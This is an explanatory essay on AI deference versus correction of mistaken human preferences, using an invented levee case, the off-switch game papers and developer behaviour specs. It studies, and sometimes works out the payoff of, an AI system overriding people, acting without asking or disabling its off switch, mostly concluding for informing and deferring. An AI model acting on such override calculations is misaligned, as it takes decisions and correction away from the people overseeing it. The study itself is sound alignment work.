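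Her standards won't settle every detail, such as whether to show the map before the percentages. If she is still undecided after seeing both, the system should record that, instead of choosing the order that produces the answer it predicted.

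## Acting when the stated and the informed preference differ

A system that suspects a mistake still has to decide what to do. Fred's friend had six options, and each has a counterpart in the invented town, where the official has refused the levee. The system can also ask, delay or refuse.

| Option | For Fred | For the invented official |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell him to ask for box B | Tell her that her damage figure is wrong |
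| Let the person look | Open both boxes | Show her the damage estimates |
| Override | Hand him box B | Order the levee |
| Remove an option | Destroy box A | Let the deadline for every other plan pass |
| Rearrange things | Move the diamond into box A | Rebuild the riverside road high enough to act as a levee |
| Let the mistake happen | Hand him box A | Leave the riverside unprotected |
| Ask | Ask what he wants the box for | Ask if she would still refuse if a flood did $40m of damage |
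| Delay | Keep both boxes for now | Keep the levee money in the budget for another year |
| Refuse | Give him neither box | Decline to write the plan, and say so |

Rearranging things works well for Fred because he cares about the diamond and not the box, but it could go badly wrong in the town. A raised road blocks the view of the river just as a wall does, so an official who refused the levee to keep the view would lose it without being told first. Letting the mistake happen also works better for Fred than for the town. He loses one diamond and learns to choose boxes better, whereas a flood would cost the town $40m, and there is a 74% chance that no flood will come and the official will learn nothing.

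A system can refuse a request for reasons unrelated to what the teacher wants. When Yudkowsky considers whether killing a man on Fred's behalf would count as helping Fred, he adds that he wouldn't do it anyway, because he doesn't have to help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Similarly, a system could refuse to build a levee that would flood the next village without claiming that the official, deep down, wants it to refuse.

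### Building, asking or obeying

Suppose the invented official has said that a flood is almost impossible, which makes the system 90% sure that her refusal is a mistake. If it is a mistake, the levee is worth $4.4m. If it isn't, she values the view at $14.4m, and building the levee would lose $10m by her own values. Asking first costs $0.1m and means telling her the odds and the damage, asking again and following her answer. The table assumes that her answer shows for certain whether her refusal was a mistake.

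| Choice | If the refusal is a mistake (90%) | If she prizes the view (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | $4.4m | −$10m | $2.96m |
| Ask first | $4.3m | −$0.1m | $3.86m |
| Obey the refusal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With these costs, asking is the best choice when the system is between about 2% and 99% sure that she is mistaken. Below that range it does better to obey, and above it, to build at once. If it couldn't ask, it would do better to build than to obey once it was more than 69% sure.

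Delay often costs less than people expect. If the official is away for a year, the town runs a 1% risk of a $40m flood, so waiting costs about $0.4m if her refusal was a mistake. Waiting and then asking is worth

0.9 × ($4.4m − $0.4m) − $0.1m = $3.5m,

which is still more than building today. With these figures, the system could wait about two and a half years before building without her became the better choice.

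The system can also still build the levee after waiting, but building it may destroy something permanently. Suppose the foundations would go through an old quay, and losing the quay would raise the cost of a wrong decision from $10m to $40m. The system is as confident as before, but building at once is now worth 0.9 × $4.4m − 0.1 × $40m = −$0.04m, while asking is still worth $3.86m.

The system can be justified in acting alone when a measure is cheap and temporary. Suppose the river in the invented town is rising, there is a 50% chance of a flood tonight, and nobody can reach the official. The system can put up a barrier for $0.2m that workers can take down in a week. The barrier would prevent $20m of expected damage. The official values 30 years of the view at $14.4m, so a week of it is worth less than $10,000 to her, and she would want the barrier whichever explanation of her refusal is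 true. If the town has given the system authority over temporary barriers, it should put this one up and tell her as soon as it can.

### The off-switch game

A system that expects to gain by acting alone may also have a reason to stop people from interfering. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. A plan that goes ahead is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

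If the human is rational, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then the smaller of two quantities:

- the chance that the plan is good × its average value if it is good
- the chance that the plan is bad × its average loss if it is bad.

For the levee, these are 0.9 × $4.4m = $3.96m and 0.1 × $10m = $1m, so waiting gains $1m before the cost of asking. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot with this model has a reason not to disable its off switch, even when it is fairly confident in the plan, because the human presses the switch only when pressing it helps her.

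The result depends on a connection between pressing the switch and the human's interests. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it exposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the information it needs to drive correctly, and the toddler wouldn't recognise a fault in its driving, so the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

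Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that underestimates its own knowledge keeps waiting for approval it doesn't need. This makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Another limitation is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

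### When the human's answer is wrong

A misinformed official is closer to the toddler than to the rational human. Suppose the system proposes the levee to the hypothetical official without mentioning the damage. She will refuse whether she is mistaken about the damage or prizes the view, so deferring to her is worth nothing, while building at once is worth $2.96m. Telling her the true damage improves her decision, and because her answer then depends on what she wants, it also restores the system's incentive to wait for that answer and respect it.

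Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error as noise, so people in their model rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. Mistakes caused by a false belief don't become rarer as the stakes rise. An official who wrongly thinks a flood would do $15m of damage will refuse the levee every time, however much the town stands to lose.

Even a few wrong answers can give an assistant reason to stop deferring to its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If her answers are always right, she says yes 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answers are wrong more than about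 1.2% of the time, because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself, the assistant does better to book without asking.

The flood planner is also 90% sure, but it can tolerate far more error because the stakes are different. If the official's answer is wrong with probability e in either case, asking is worth 3.86 − 4.96e, in millions of dollars, which stays above $2.96m until e reaches about 18%. An unwanted levee loses more than twice what a wanted one gains. An unwanted hotel loses the user only 5 on average, while a wanted one gains her 45, so asking protects her from very little. A system therefore can't decide whether to ask from its confidence alone.

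Neth also distinguishes deferring to someone from learning from them. Suppose the invented official's answers are wrong a quarter of the time. If she refuses again, the probability that her refusal is a mistake falls from 90% to 0.225/0.300 = 75%. This is still above 69%, the threshold at which building becomes better than obeying, so a system that was free to ignore her would build whatever she answered.

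One may reply that ignoring her is right if the system has good grounds for its confidence. Neth accepts that it can look reasonable, but only if the system's starting probabilities are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If the human can give misleading answers, designers have to specify the starting probabilities well instead, which may be just as hard. His most serious example, borrowed from Stuart Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident system might carry it out without asking, although few decisions more clearly call for asking.

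### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows at least as much as the robot about what matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

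| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, and she can't see which code it has, her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. This earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It doesn't ask about old code because that code can do little harm, and because she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works.

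Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. The invented town lies between these extremes, since the planner knows the damage and the official knows what the river means to her. If the planner could pass on everything relevant it has observed, the official could make the decision alone. Passing on only part of it is less safe. In some cases, giving the human more information or allowing a little communication makes the best policy less deferential, because the assistant can then ask selectively. These results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the two sides interact only once.

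### When the system's model of the teacher is wrong

So far we have assumed that the 90% is accurate, but a system may be overconfident. If it is right in only 60% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, building at once is worth 0.6 × $4.4m − 0.4 × $10m = −$1.36m, while asking is still worth $2.54m. An auditor can test for overconfidence by collecting past cases in which the system reported 90% confidence and counting how many teachers changed their minds after learning the facts. That count is useful only if the system didn't steer them.

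*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys a person with one that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on those. The paper proves that the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, provided its model of her is correct and it uses the evidence as well as possible. Unless she is perfectly rational, the second robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying her. The more often she errs, the more it can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

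This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the official cares about. Suppose the flood planner's model contains only cost and damage. The official orders dredging, which costs more than the wetland and prevents less damage, because she wants to keep the meadows dry for grazing. No weighting of cost and damage can explain her order, so the planner treats it as a mistake and builds the wetland. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

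Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot adopts whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable, so it should follow almost any first order, since some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. For the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one had that order come first. If it would have rejected too many, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, the robot with this test did better than the same robot without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

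They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now. Their argument for disobedience is also weaker when the teacher is misinformed. The person in their model knows what she wants and makes random errors, which average out over many orders. The official's false damage figure, however, biases every order about floods in the same direction. A planner that doesn't allow for this will wrongly infer that the official cares little about floods, and will disobey her on that basis.

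### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks an adult in his right mind should hear a warning and then decide for himself.

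The philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't really the person's own, for example because of ignorance, or for as long as it takes to find out. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop people who know exactly what they are doing. If the man knew the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist might stop him.

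Correcting a misinformed preference is a form of soft paternalism, which Mill's example seems to support only under strict conditions: the danger is certain, there is no time to warn the man, and he can still cross once he has heard the truth. In the invented town, the temporary barrier nearly meets these conditions. The permanent levee doesn't, because the system has months to warn the official and she couldn't easily undo the result.

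Soft paternalism can also become hard paternalism without anyone admitting it. Every teacher lacks some facts, so a system that disagrees with the official's answer can always attribute it to another mistake. The system can guard against this by stating, before it speaks to her, which mistake it suspects and what answer would show that the suspicion was wrong. If it suspects that she has the damage figure wrong, and she accepts the true figure and still refuses, it should stop looking for reasons to overrule her unless it finds new evidence.

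A harder case is de Font-Reaulx's example of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. If the smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, it can first tell them about the risks. If they believe the assistant and no longer want to smoke, there is nothing left to decide. If they believe it and still want the cigarettes, a soft paternalist has no objection. The decision remains difficult if the smoker rejects the evidence, because their choice still rests on a false belief that the assistant can't correct.

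Yudkowsky thinks that, between people, Fred settles the matter by saying he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky distrusts anyone, such as a politician, who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, though he accepts exceptions such as parents and children. His exception for very powerful machines includes refusing fatal wishes, and he sees little moral difference between granting such a wish and shooting the person. The cigarette order is closer to the ordinary human case because the smoker can buy cigarettes elsewhere and can change their mind next week. The assistant should therefore place the order or openly decline. Pretending that the shop has sold out would be worse than either, because it would take the decision away from the smoker without their knowledge.

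Yudkowsky also demands less evidence for preventing something than for bringing it about. Under this rule, if the invented official orders a levee and the system suspects that it will attract houses to the riverside, the system should pause and check with her. If she refuses a levee, the system should be slow to build one. The rule is ambiguous, because one could also describe building the levee as preventing a flood. The best justification for it is that stopping usually leaves more options open than acting. That justification mostly fails when stopping would close off options, as when the river is already rising.

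The strongest argument for correction is that obedience can harm the person it is meant to respect. In the flood example, obeying the official's refusal gives up $4.4m nine times in ten for a view that she doesn't value that highly. But these figures count only the results of the decision. The official may also mind losing the right to make it, and she may stop telling the system things if it overrules her. If overruling her did harm equivalent to $3m, building at once would be worth nothing on average. Asking her avoids that harm and still corrects most mistakes, so the argument mainly supports informing her. It supports overriding her only when she can't answer in time and the action is easy to undo, or when she can't understand the choice at all.

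### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have to turn these arguments into instructions. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. To help people well, Claude should pay attention to five things:

- what they want right now, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally"
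- the goals behind the request
- standards they would expect without mentioning them
- their right to make decisions about their own lives
- their long-term wellbeing.

Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but needn't fix them. If the person wants the fix done in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it their way. Anthropic applies something close to an informed-preference test to dependence on Claude. Dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer may be happy never to learn how to write a piece of code, unless they have said they want to improve.

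Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but Anthropic considers needless questions during simple tasks a fault. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so openly, though it needn't always give its reasons. A system that quietly weakened a flood plan and presented it as the best it could do would break this rule.

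If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop an action, it wants Claude to comply and voice any disagreement, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic argues that stopping rarely does harm, while training may have left Claude with bad values or mistaken beliefs that it can't detect. This rule doesn't rely on Claude being uncertain, whereas in the off-switch game the robot has less incentive to wait as it becomes more confident. Neth's objection about starting probabilities therefore has less force against the rule. But the rule works only if training succeeds in instilling it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

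OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revises it often. The February 2025 version instructed the model to speak up if a user's plan seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once they had acknowledged the concern. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that version, also lists its rules about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm and not encouraging self-harm.

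Both companies have told their models to raise a concern and then leave an ordinary decision to the user, but they described the concern differently. OpenAI's 2025 rule was to check a plan against the user's own goals, which is close to asking what the user would want if informed. Anthropic also gives weight to wellbeing, which can count against something an informed user still wants. An assistant following OpenAI's rule would have little more to say to the smoker who accepts the health risks, but Claude would still have a reason for concern, though not for lecturing.

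Neither approach to a user's autonomy fully settles the levee case. Anthropic limits that autonomy to matters within the user's "own life and purview", and distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from others whose interests it should consider. The hypothetical official has authority over the town's flood plan, but the residents by the river would bear the damage. If she understands the odds and still refuses the levee, the planner should respect her decision about the town's money and view, but it should not tell the residents that they are safe.
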